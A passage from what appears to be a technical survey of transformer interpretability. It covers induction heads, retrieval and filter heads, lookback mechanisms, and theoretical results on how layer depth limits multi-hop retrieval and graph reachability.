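He then runs the rest of the network and reads off the bit. For h heads, vectors of m entries and p bits of precision per number, Alice's message is a constant times h·m·p bits long. It can't be shorter than k bits, where k is about half the length of the text. The product h·m·p must therefore grow at least in proportion to that length and, as with triples, a larger MLP doesn't change this.

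This argument fails when there is a second layer. Once a previous-token head has run, the vector at Alice's third bit also depends on Bob's question mark, so Alice cannot compute her share without knowing i. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector size are enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

The bound describes how model size must grow with text length, and it rules out little at ordinary lengths. With 12 heads, 768 entries and 16 bits, h·m·p is already about 147,000, so the theorem excludes such a model only for texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. One-layer models fail on much shorter texts. The bound may be loose at those lengths, but difficulty in training is probably also a cause. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who found it hard to train one-layer transformers on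 the task but succeeded with two layers.

### How the circuit forms in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated sequences of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's score. They also measured in-context learning, defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly in the same window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The advantage at the 500th token rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a 0.4-nat advantage corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high. The one-layer model developed no induction heads and showed little in-context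 learning.

In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs there, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

Other things might have developed in the same window, though. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have been learning to compose heads in general, with induction heads as only one result. To test the link more directly, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

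k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

The head learns a number s, between 0 and 1, that sets how much each token's key is mixed with the previous token's key. The keys then contain the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply, so one layer is enough to form an induction head. The proof by Sanford and colleagues no longer applies, since Alice's keys now depend on Bob's tokens. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without it. Barez and colleagues consider this stronger evidence about development than ablation in a finished model, which leaves open whether the head's formation caused the ability.

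Muşat and colleagues studied how an induction head forms in a simplified task. The model reads pairs of random items and labels, then must give the label of one of the items. They proved that during training the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace, however many parameters the model has, and in their experiments only three of those dimensions mattered. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the label with the matching item, and one outputs that label. When they held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner. The training time needed to form it grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context takes about four times as much training. These results assume weights that start at zero, idealised training on the whole data distribution, and a simplified architecture without MLPs. It's hard to say how much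 carries over to a language model, where the data are far less uniform.

The abrupt change doesn't seem to need a special batch of data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training samples contributed most to induction heads and finds that those samples are spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when 95 per cent of the samples in the critical window were masked. The change may be abrupt because each part of the circuit is of little use without the others, so steady progress on the parts improves predictions only once all of them are in place.

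Attention patterns do not all appear at once during training, which weakens the idea that attention starts to work at a single moment. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks three models with about a billion parameters and compares when induction forms with when attention begins to concentrate on the start token. In the two models that shared a training corpus, one transition took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to appear as the other, and one was gradual while the other was sharp.

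Models also develop fewer induction heads when another component does the copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and repeated random sequences more accurately.

### What induction heads account for

The causal evidence is strongest in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism there only suggestive, because attention and MLPs may produce in-context learning jointly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports another test, in a small two-layer model. When the first-layer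 heads could affect the output only through the second layer, accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, so those heads contributed almost entirely through the induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. Their evidence was the coincidence in time, based on as few as 15 snapshots per model, and some examples of individual heads. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met their definition of an induction head also attended to the matching word when the model translated a sentence. Another was tested on made-up lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, and put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) has since identified heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens. These heads make it plausible that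 induction supports more than literal repetition, but they don't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on it.

Later experiments have narrowed the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in 12 language models and measured few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task after a few examples in the prompt. This ability depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The output of these heads encodes the task itself (for instance, "give the opposite"). Many of them began as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

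If induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, they may help without being required. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without the loss on any token that an induction circuit could have predicted. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads and never showed the abrupt change during training. They still learned to do few-shot tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt.

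Part of the disagreement with the 2022 results comes from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predict late tokens than early ones, while Yin and Steinhardt tested few-shot tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies both measures to three models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training and one that runs its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the gain on late tokens. At high removal rates, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one on both measures.

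## How do trained language models use retrieval?

Induction heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Answering a question about a long report takes more than that, because the sentence with the answer may share few words with the question. Several research groups have looked inside pretrained language models for the heads that find that sentence.

### Heads that copy from a long text

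Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used a test known as needle in a haystack. They put one sentence, the needle, into a long text about other subjects and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. In one example, the needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they recorded where each attention head put its highest weight. They counted the token as retrieved by a head if that position was inside the needle and held the same token. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens it retrieved, so a head that retrieved nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9.

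Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. In models from four families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Fine-tuned models had nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models, which suggests the heads form in pretraining.

The score measures only whether a head's attention coincides with the model's output, so an ordinary induction head could get much of the same score. Once the model has written "eat a", a head that finds the same words in the needle will attend to the next word, "sandwich", without using the question.

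Ablation gives stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. With the strongest heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. As more heads were disabled, it gave fluent but made-up answers, such as advice to go to the beach. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, as many heads do when nothing matches.

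An active retrieval head doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When some models answered incorrectly with no heads disabled, their retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text.

The same heads matter for other tasks that depend on the input. In Mistral-7B, disabling them lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2 per cent in one condition and 23.1 per cent in another. On standard reasoning and knowledge tests, disabling them had little effect when the model answered directly, but a large effect when it wrote out a chain of thought. Wu and colleagues think this is because each written step refers back to the question and to earlier steps. If so, a model that writes out a search over many passes would depend on these heads to retrieve the steps it has already written.

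### Which heads count as retrieval heads?

A head can find the relevant passage without copying a word from it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore ignored the output and measured how much attention goes from the question to the documents that contain the answer:

score(h) = (1/|q|) Σₜ Σⱼ A_h(t → j)

Here t runs over the |q| tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of the relevant documents, and A_h is the attention weight in head h. If a question has two tokens that put 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention on the relevant documents, the head scores 0.2.

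The new score picks out mostly different heads. When Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 70 questions about long chat histories, only 8 of the top 32 were also in the top 32 for copying. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads reduced the model's performance on the needle test to almost nothing. Disabling the 32 copying heads reduced it much less, which is striking because they, unlike the query-focused heads, were selected using that test. Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their heads work better.

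The heads can also serve as a search engine, ranking passages by the attention they receive. With 16 query-focused heads of the same model, the top results contained 85.6 per cent of the relevant passages in the chat histories, compared with 81.5 per cent for copying heads, 73.2 per cent for all heads and 59.8 per cent for random ones.

A model can retrieve the right passage and still fail to answer the question. In a test on claims about books, the attention of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 94.6 per cent of the relevant chapters in the top five, close to the 98.2 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model. But the small model judged only 24.4 per cent of the claims correctly from those chapters, compared with 74.1 per cent for the large one, so its main weakness in this test was in using what it had retrieved.

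Both scores are averages over many texts, so they yield one fixed list of heads per model. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. On average, only 28 per cent of the heads that met it at either of two successive tokens met it at both.

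Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice, first to find which heads were copying and then with those heads disabled. This lowered accuracy on the needle test far more than disabling a similar number of heads from the top of the fixed list. As they disabled more of the active heads, some heads from the fixed list began to copy in their place, but accuracy still fell from 100 per cent to zero by the time 20 were disabled.

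The comparison favours the heads chosen at each step, because Lin and colleagues selected them for attending to the correct next token at that moment, whereas some heads on the fixed list were inactive, so disabling them would have had little effect. The result shows that the remaining heads cannot take over within the same pass, but it is weaker evidence that each active head has a unique function. In a practical test where the model could see only the text around the most-attended positions, the benefit of choosing heads at each step varied by model. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.51 to 0.56, but in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, with 0.54 against 0.50.

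### Retrieval by relation

In the needle test, a model can copy the answer from a sentence in the text, but other questions require it to work out which things belong together. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

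Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, first labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Between layers 20 and 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" encode that these are the second character and the second container. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains both labels and its own label as the second drink. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels also reach the last position of the prompt, where they act as a query that matches the labels stored at "coffee". This first lookup returns only the label "second drink". Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookup uses that label to find the drink and fetch the word "coffee".

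Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. One copy of a label, the address, is stored alongside the information to be fetched, and another copy, the pointer, is moved to the position where that information will be used. They suggest that this is useful because the question comes after the story. The model can store the labels while processing the story and fetch the drink only if the question asks about it.

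The best evidence comes from an activation-patching experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, in which the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the last position from the run on that story into the run on the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the vector already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original story and doesn't occur in the second. This result makes sense if the copied vector encoded "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story.

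In a further experiment, the story stated that one character can see the other. Changing only the sentence about who can see whom affected the answer up to about layer 23, and changing only the question and answer positions affected it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer was affected only when both were changed together, as would be expected if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what this lookup fetches, because with only two characters several possibilities predict the same answers.

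The stories follow a fixed template, and the main experiments used only cases that the model answered correctly. Still, they show that a large pretrained model can chain two lookups, with the result of the first determining where the second reads.

### Three routes to the same answer

The labels "first" and "second" are enough to tell two drinks apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model must say what Tim loves. It could find "tea" by position, as the food or drink in the fourth pair, or lexically, as the item bound to the name Tim. It could also use what they call a reflexive route, a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

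All three routes give the same answer on the first text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a second text to distinguish them. In it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last position from this text into the run on the first one, just before the layers that fetch the answer.

| Route | Information in the copied vector | Answer it produces in the first text |
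| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional | second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |

If the copied vector had no effect, the model would still answer "tea", so the output shows which kind of information controlled the lookup. In Gemma-2-2B, the positional route dominated at the beginning and end of lists of 20 groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and the lexical and reflexive routes mattered more. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the positional information was imprecise. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combines the three routes predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

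The reflexive route is useful because the causal mask prevents each position from reading later ones. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the text. The vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so a lookup can't find Tim by matching on tea. But the position of "tea" can read from "Tim" and store a pointer back to it, which a later lookup can use. An answer of "pie" isn't conclusive evidence for this route, because the copied vector might already have contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and report a separate experiment to rule it out.

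Their results suggest that the account of Prakash and colleagues does not fully extend to long lists. Order labels can explain a model's answers when a story has two characters, but they become unreliable in the middle of a long list, where models also use names and direct pointers.

### Heads that filter a list

Models can also retrieve an item because it meets a condition. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and then asked it to find the fruit. At the end of the prompt, some heads in the middle layers attended almost entirely to "Peach". Sen Sharma and colleagues called these filter heads and asked whether the query in such a head encodes the condition "is a fruit".

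Researchers took the query vectors from attention heads in a prompt that asked for a fruit and put them into the same heads in a second prompt, which had a different list and asked for a vehicle. With the new list "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone", for example, the heads' attention moved from "Scooter" to "Peach". When the researchers replaced the query vectors in 79 heads at once, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, the model ranked the fruit above every other item in 86.3 per cent of 512 tests.

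The heads seem to encode the condition of being a fruit, not just the particular fruit from the first list. A query that encoded a plum, for example, might match the peach because the two are similar. To test for this, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none. Those queries still worked in 80 per cent of tests.

The keys carry the other half of the match. When Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78.3 per cent of cases. They could even combine conditions by adding queries. The sum of a "fruit" query and a "vehicle" query made the model choose an item that was either one in 65 per cent of tests. The dot product explains why this can work:

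(q₁ + q₂) · k = q₁ · k + q₂ · k

An item that matches either query strongly gets a high total, so the sum acts roughly like the word "or".

The model depends heavily on these heads to find the right item. When Sen Sharma and colleagues ablated the 79 heads, by letting the end of the prompt read only the start token through them, accuracy fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent. Ablating the same number of random heads left it at 99.6 per cent. But the model didn't need filter heads for every task with a list. Ablating the heads they had identified for counting left accuracy at 89.8 per cent, and accuracy on questions about whether a list contains a certain kind of item stayed at 98.6 per cent.

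Filter heads identified using object categories worked nearly as well for professions (83.6 per cent), less well for nationalities (50.4) and hardly at all for rhymes (4.1). Telling the model in advance to recall the people's nationalities raised the nationality figure to 62.5 per cent. This fits the idea that a filter head can match only on properties that earlier layers have already written into the items' vectors.

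How a model retrieves an item from a list depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. If the question comes first, the model can use it while processing each item and mark the right one immediately. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed any such marks by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text. Accuracy dropped to 46.1 per cent when the question came first, but stayed at 96.1 per cent when it came last. When they planted a mark on a wrong item in a question-first prompt, the model tended to choose that item. The intact model is 99.3 per cent accurate with either order, so its behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference.

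### How close is this to search?

A filter head scores every item in a list against a condition and selects the best match, all in one layer. Scoring and selecting are two of the four parts of a search. The list comes from the prompt, and these experiments don't show the head adding items to it. Kim and colleagues gave their networks a similar role in controlled tests, where the environment supplied the options.

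The scoring is also simpler than a search usually needs. Whether a peach is a fruit is a fixed property, while a chess program has to estimate how good a move is from the positions it could lead to. A head could still select the best move if earlier layers had computed such an estimate and stored it with each candidate, but those layers would then have done most of the difficult work.

In a lookback, unlike in a single filter head, one lookup determines the next. But lookbacks follow a single path to a fact that is already in the text. Prakash and colleagues found no set of rejected alternatives that the model could return to if the first lookup went wrong. Keeping such a set would not be trivial. If a network addressed the alternatives by their order, the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it might confuse neighbours once the list got long. It could address them by distinctive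 content instead, but only if they had such content to match.

On this evidence, the mechanisms are at most search-like, and they may not be parts of one larger procedure. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied selection from lists, and Prakash and colleagues studied relations in stories, but neither group showed a model passing a filter head's output into a lookback, generating new candidates from the result and filtering again.

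### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not what information it copies from them, so a map of the weights is an incomplete record of what the model was doing. In the story about Carla, for example, both lookups read from the position of "coffee", so their attention maps could look alike, even though the first lookup fetches an order label and the second fetches the word itself.

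Attention patterns also don't show when the model made its choice. In the list task, the end of the prompt may attend to "Peach" because a filter head has just tested the items, or because the model marked the peach several tokens earlier. Sen Sharma and colleagues had to change the vectors to tell these cases apart.

Some positions attract attention whatever the question is. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by running the model on the same documents with the empty question "N/A" and subtracting the attention each document then receives. In their tests on questions that require several facts, Lin and colleagues leave out the start token and the most recent tokens when they calculate a head's score. Both corrections are reasonable, but they make a head's rank depend partly on the researcher's choices.

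Attention weights can provide some evidence of what a head does, since the filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found by intervention did tend to attend to the right items. Interventions also need careful interpretation, because different interventions test different things. For example, transplanting the queries of function-vector heads, which encode the task, made the model follow the new condition in only 0.2 per cent of tests, so these heads don't appear to carry the condition. But ablating them reduced accuracy to 88.3 per cent, so they may contribute something else, such as the expected form of the answer.

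Lin and colleagues found that a model's final vector at one step predicts which heads will retrieve at later steps. The strongest correlation they could extract was 0.966 for the same step and 0.915 for two steps ahead. They interpret this as a sign of internal planning, but neither kind of intervention has been used to test that claim. A model that is halfway through copying a sentence will probably still be copying it two tokens later, and its vector may encode only that. To show planning, they would have to change the part of the vector that predicts the later retrieval and find that the retrieval changes with it.

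## How many retrieval steps can a stack of layers chain?

In a lookback, the result of one lookup determines where a second one reads. Some questions need a longer chain of lookups. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) gives an example in which Alice lives in Switzerland, Bob lives with Alice, Charlie with Bob and David with Charlie. To work out where David lives, a model can go from David to Charlie, then to Bob, then to Alice and finally to Switzerland. Each step is a hop, a retrieval whose result determines where the next one reads. A chain of a hundred hops can take far fewer than a hundred layers, even though dependent lookups have to happen in successive layers.

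### One hop per layer, or doubling

The simplest method uses one layer for each link in the chain. The position that has to produce the answer holds a pointer, which is the information a query needs to find the next position in the chain. In each layer, a head follows the current pointer and fetches the next one, so L layers can follow L links. The other positions stay unchanged.

In doubling, every position follows its own pointer in every layer and copies the pointer it finds there. If p(i) is the position that i points to, one layer replaces it with

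p′(i) = p(p(i))

At first, every position has a pointer that spans one link. The pointer at its target also spans one link, so when the position copies that pointer, it gets one that spans two links from where it stands. In the next layer both pointers span two links, so copying gives a pointer that spans four, and the layer after that gives one that spans eight.

The table shows this for a path of eight links, with positions numbered in path order. The model has to answer at position 0, and position 8 holds the answer. Position 8 points to itself, so pointers that reach the end stay there.

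| Position | Points to at the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Position 0 reads from position 1 in the first layer, position 2 in the second, and position 4 in the third, after which it points to position 8. Reaching position 8 from the same start at one hop per layer would take seven layers.

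Doubling works only if all the positions compute in parallel. When position 0 reads from position 4 in layer 3, position 4 must already hold the pointer to 8, because a head can read only what earlier layers have computed. Position 4 got that pointer in layer 2 from position 6, which got it in layer 1 from position 7. Position 4 has no information about whether the question's chain will pass through it, so every position has to update its pointer, even if that pointer is never used.

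The answer at position 0 depends on seven of the 27 lookups in the table: four in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. One hop per layer also takes seven lookups, so doubling doesn't reduce the work on the path itself, but does lookups in parallel. The other 20 lookups in the table are wasted, but an attention layer runs a lookup at every position anyway.

In a language model, the causal mask also requires every pointer to lead to an earlier position, so position 0 would have to come last in the text and position 8 first.

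### The k-hop task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a task that repeats the step of an induction head k times. One hop goes from the current token to its latest earlier occurrence, and from there to the position just after it. In symbols, a hop from position i leads to

find(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which xⱼ₋₁ = xᵢ

Their example is the sequence

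b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last token is "a" at position 12. The latest earlier "a" is at position 6, and "b" follows it at position 7, so the one-hop answer is "b". The latest "b" before position 7 is at position 4, and "c" follows it at position 5, so the two-hop answer is "c". There is no third hop, because "c" doesn't occur before position 5.

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with one head per layer and vectors of fixed size can solve this task in a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of k. If k is a power of two, log₂ k + 2 layers are enough, so six layers are enough for 16 hops. For other values of k, the network combines jumps of different lengths (5 is 4 + 1), which needs at most one more layer than the largest power of two below k.

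The first two layers form an induction circuit, except that the second head fetches both the token at the position it finds and that position's address. Each later layer doubles the number of hops that a stored address spans. In the example, position 7 obtains the address of position 5 in the second layer, and position 12 reads that address from position 7 in the third. Every hop goes to an earlier position, so the causal mask doesn't block it.

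From the third layer on, the heads match addresses, which have to be exact. The proof encodes each position as a point on a circle, like the numbers in the pair puzzle, so neighbouring positions get nearly equal scores. In a text of 100 tokens, a head would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500 to put 90 per cent of its weight on the right position. Language models probably don't have such exact addresses, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that positional information was imprecise in the middle of lists of only 20 groups.

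### Could fewer layers be enough?

Sanford and colleagues argue that no small transformer can do much better than logarithmic depth, but their argument depends on an unproven conjecture about networks of computers. Suppose a graph with N nodes is either one large ring or two rings of half the size. Its links are spread over many machines, each able to store only a small part of the graph. In each round, the machines compute on what they have and exchange messages. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that they need a number of rounds proportional to log N to find out which graph it is. The problem is hard because every node has two neighbours in both cases, so no machine can tell which graph it is from a small part alone.

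The conjecture applies to transformers because such machines can simulate a transformer using a constant number of rounds per layer, and a transformer that solves the k-hop task can tell the two graphs apart. Sanford and colleagues write out a graph with k links as a sequence in which every two hops move one link along a ring, so k hops cover k/2 links. The walk ends at its starting node if there are two rings and on the opposite side of the ring if there is one. A transformer that solved the task with depth growing more slowly than log k would therefore refute the conjecture.

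The argument applies only if the vector size times the number of heads stays well below k, because a wide enough network could collect the whole input at one position and use an MLP to compute the answer.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without assuming any conjecture, that a small transformer with a causal mask and L layers can't apply L functions in sequence to a long input. This task differs from k-hop, where doubling works despite the mask. "Small" means that heads times vector size times bits of precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)) for an input of length n. With two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, so the theorem doesn't cover any network that anyone would build.

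Adding heads to a single layer is a poor substitute for adding layers. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one layer with k heads and no MLP can't solve the task for k + 1 hops.

### Doubling in trained networks

To see whether training finds the doubling method, Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens with an alphabet of four letters. Each sequence came with a number of hops between 0 and 16. The two-layer network learned only the ordinary induction task, and its error was at least 10 per cent on every longer chain. With three layers, the error was below 1 per cent for one and two hops. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for all 16.

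These networks had vectors of 128 entries, more than the number of tokens in the text, so they may have solved part of the task by storing many earlier tokens at one position. Doubling both the vector size and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer.

The attention maps suggest that the networks did double the number of hops from one layer to the next. In the six-layer network, a head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and one in the second found the target of the first hop. For layers 3 to 6, Sanford and colleagues show heads that attended 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, whereas the hand-built network would use 1, 2, 4 and 8. That comparison covers one network on one sequence. They also measured how well the heads of a four-layer network matched the expected hops over many sequences, and again found a doubling pattern, but they didn't intervene on the heads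 to confirm it.

*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports that looped networks, which reuse the same layers, clearly beat shallow transformers on chains of 32 hops. The result comes from a single training run. It covers only accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the looped networks used doubling.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

These results allow depth to grow with the length of the chain. A trained model, however, has the same number of layers for any input length, and theorists compare such models with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that take in and output bits, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of that length. These circuits may use threshold gates,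 which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value. For instance, a threshold gate can decide whether most of its inputs are 1.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that threshold circuits of fixed depth can reproduce any transformer of fixed depth, provided that the bits per number grow only logarithmically with input length. The proof builds a subcircuit for each layer. Threshold gates can compute the sums in attention in a fixed number of steps, however long the input, so the circuit's depth is proportional to the number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than is practical, so more exact arithmetic would not lift the limit.

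Hard attention can make a transformer weaker still. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can compute. If every head attends to just one position, circuits without threshold gates can reproduce the network. These circuits define the smaller class AC⁰, which doesn't include deciding whether most of the bits in a list are 1.

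Directed reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one given node to another. It belongs to NL, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve by guessing at each step while remembering only a few places in the input. For the computer to solve a problem this way, some sequence of guesses must lead to "yes" exactly when "yes" is the correct answer. For reachability, the computer stores its current node, guesses which link to follow, and answers "yes" if it reaches the goal.

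Reachability is also one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that a TC⁰ solution to it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Complexity theorists widely conjecture, but have not proved, that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve reachability for graphs of every size in a single forward pass.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm

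A little extra depth removes this obstacle. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct a transformer that solves reachability on any graph with n nodes in 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The construction extends doubling to nodes with several outgoing links, for which one pointer is not enough. It keeps a bit B(i, j) for every pair of nodes, which is 1 if a path of limited length leads from i to j. At the start, that length is one link. Each round doubles it by the rule

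B′(i, j) = 1 if, for some node k, B(i, k) = 1 and B(k, j) = 1

The rule involves two facts at once, but a head scores candidates one at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore give every triple (i, k, j) its own position. At each of these positions, one layer checks both halves of the path, from i to k and from k to j. The next layer collects the results for each pair (i, j), so a round takes two layers.

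The TC⁰ limit concerns graphs of unlimited size and rules out little at practical sizes. By the same formula, a transformer with 32 layers can handle graphs with up to 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers can handle up to 2.1 billion. Input length becomes a problem much sooner than depth, because the construction adds n³ blank tokens to provide positions for the triples. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. The construction also uses idealised hard attention and some heads without a causal mask. So depth alone doesn't stop a large model from solving reachability, but these results don't show that any existing model can solve it.

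For undirected graphs with few links, Sanford and colleagues give a smaller construction, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the longest distance and vectors that grow slowly with the size of the graph. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that logarithmic depth is also enough for a group of related graph problems.

Adding layers is a much more efficient way to chain retrieval steps than widening the network. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length, or if it writes a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A long enough chain of thought can exceed this limit, but it may have to write out every hop. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least k chain-of-thought tokens to follow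 k hops unless it is very large, but they leave the question open for deeper transformers.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks on a related task, tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles. Neighbouring shuffles can be combined into pairs, then those pairs into fours, and so on, so logarithmic depth is enough here too. On this task, at least, training came close to what the theory allows. In networks with 6 to 24 layers, each doubling of the length a network could handle required about five more layers. Among six-layer networks, doubling the width let a network handle only about seven more shuffles.

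### Why training needs easy examples

Training doesn't always find a solution, even when one exists. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on one, two and three hops as separate tasks. According to Sanford and colleagues, four layers are enough for all three, but the networks learned only the one-hop task reliably as the inputs grew to 256 tokens. Altabaa and colleagues used at most 65,536 different examples per network, while Sanford and colleagues used about 3 million and mixed long chains with short ones.

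Muşat's experiments suggest that the mixture matters. The retrieval problem in that study gives a chain as scattered pairs, with the last link first:

… C D … B C … A B … A

The model has to output D. This chain has three hops, and with only one hop the task would be ordinary induction. Every input contains four such chains, interleaved, and represents each symbol with a random vector, so the network can't memorize particular pairs.

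Muşat trained 64 transformers, with one to eight layers, to output only the end of a three-hop chain. All of them failed. Another 64 had to output every symbol along a five-hop chain, and those with enough layers could learn the task. They always learned the first symbol of the chain first, then the second, and so on. Muşat calls this an implicit curriculum, because the earlier symbols act as easier exercises for the later ones.

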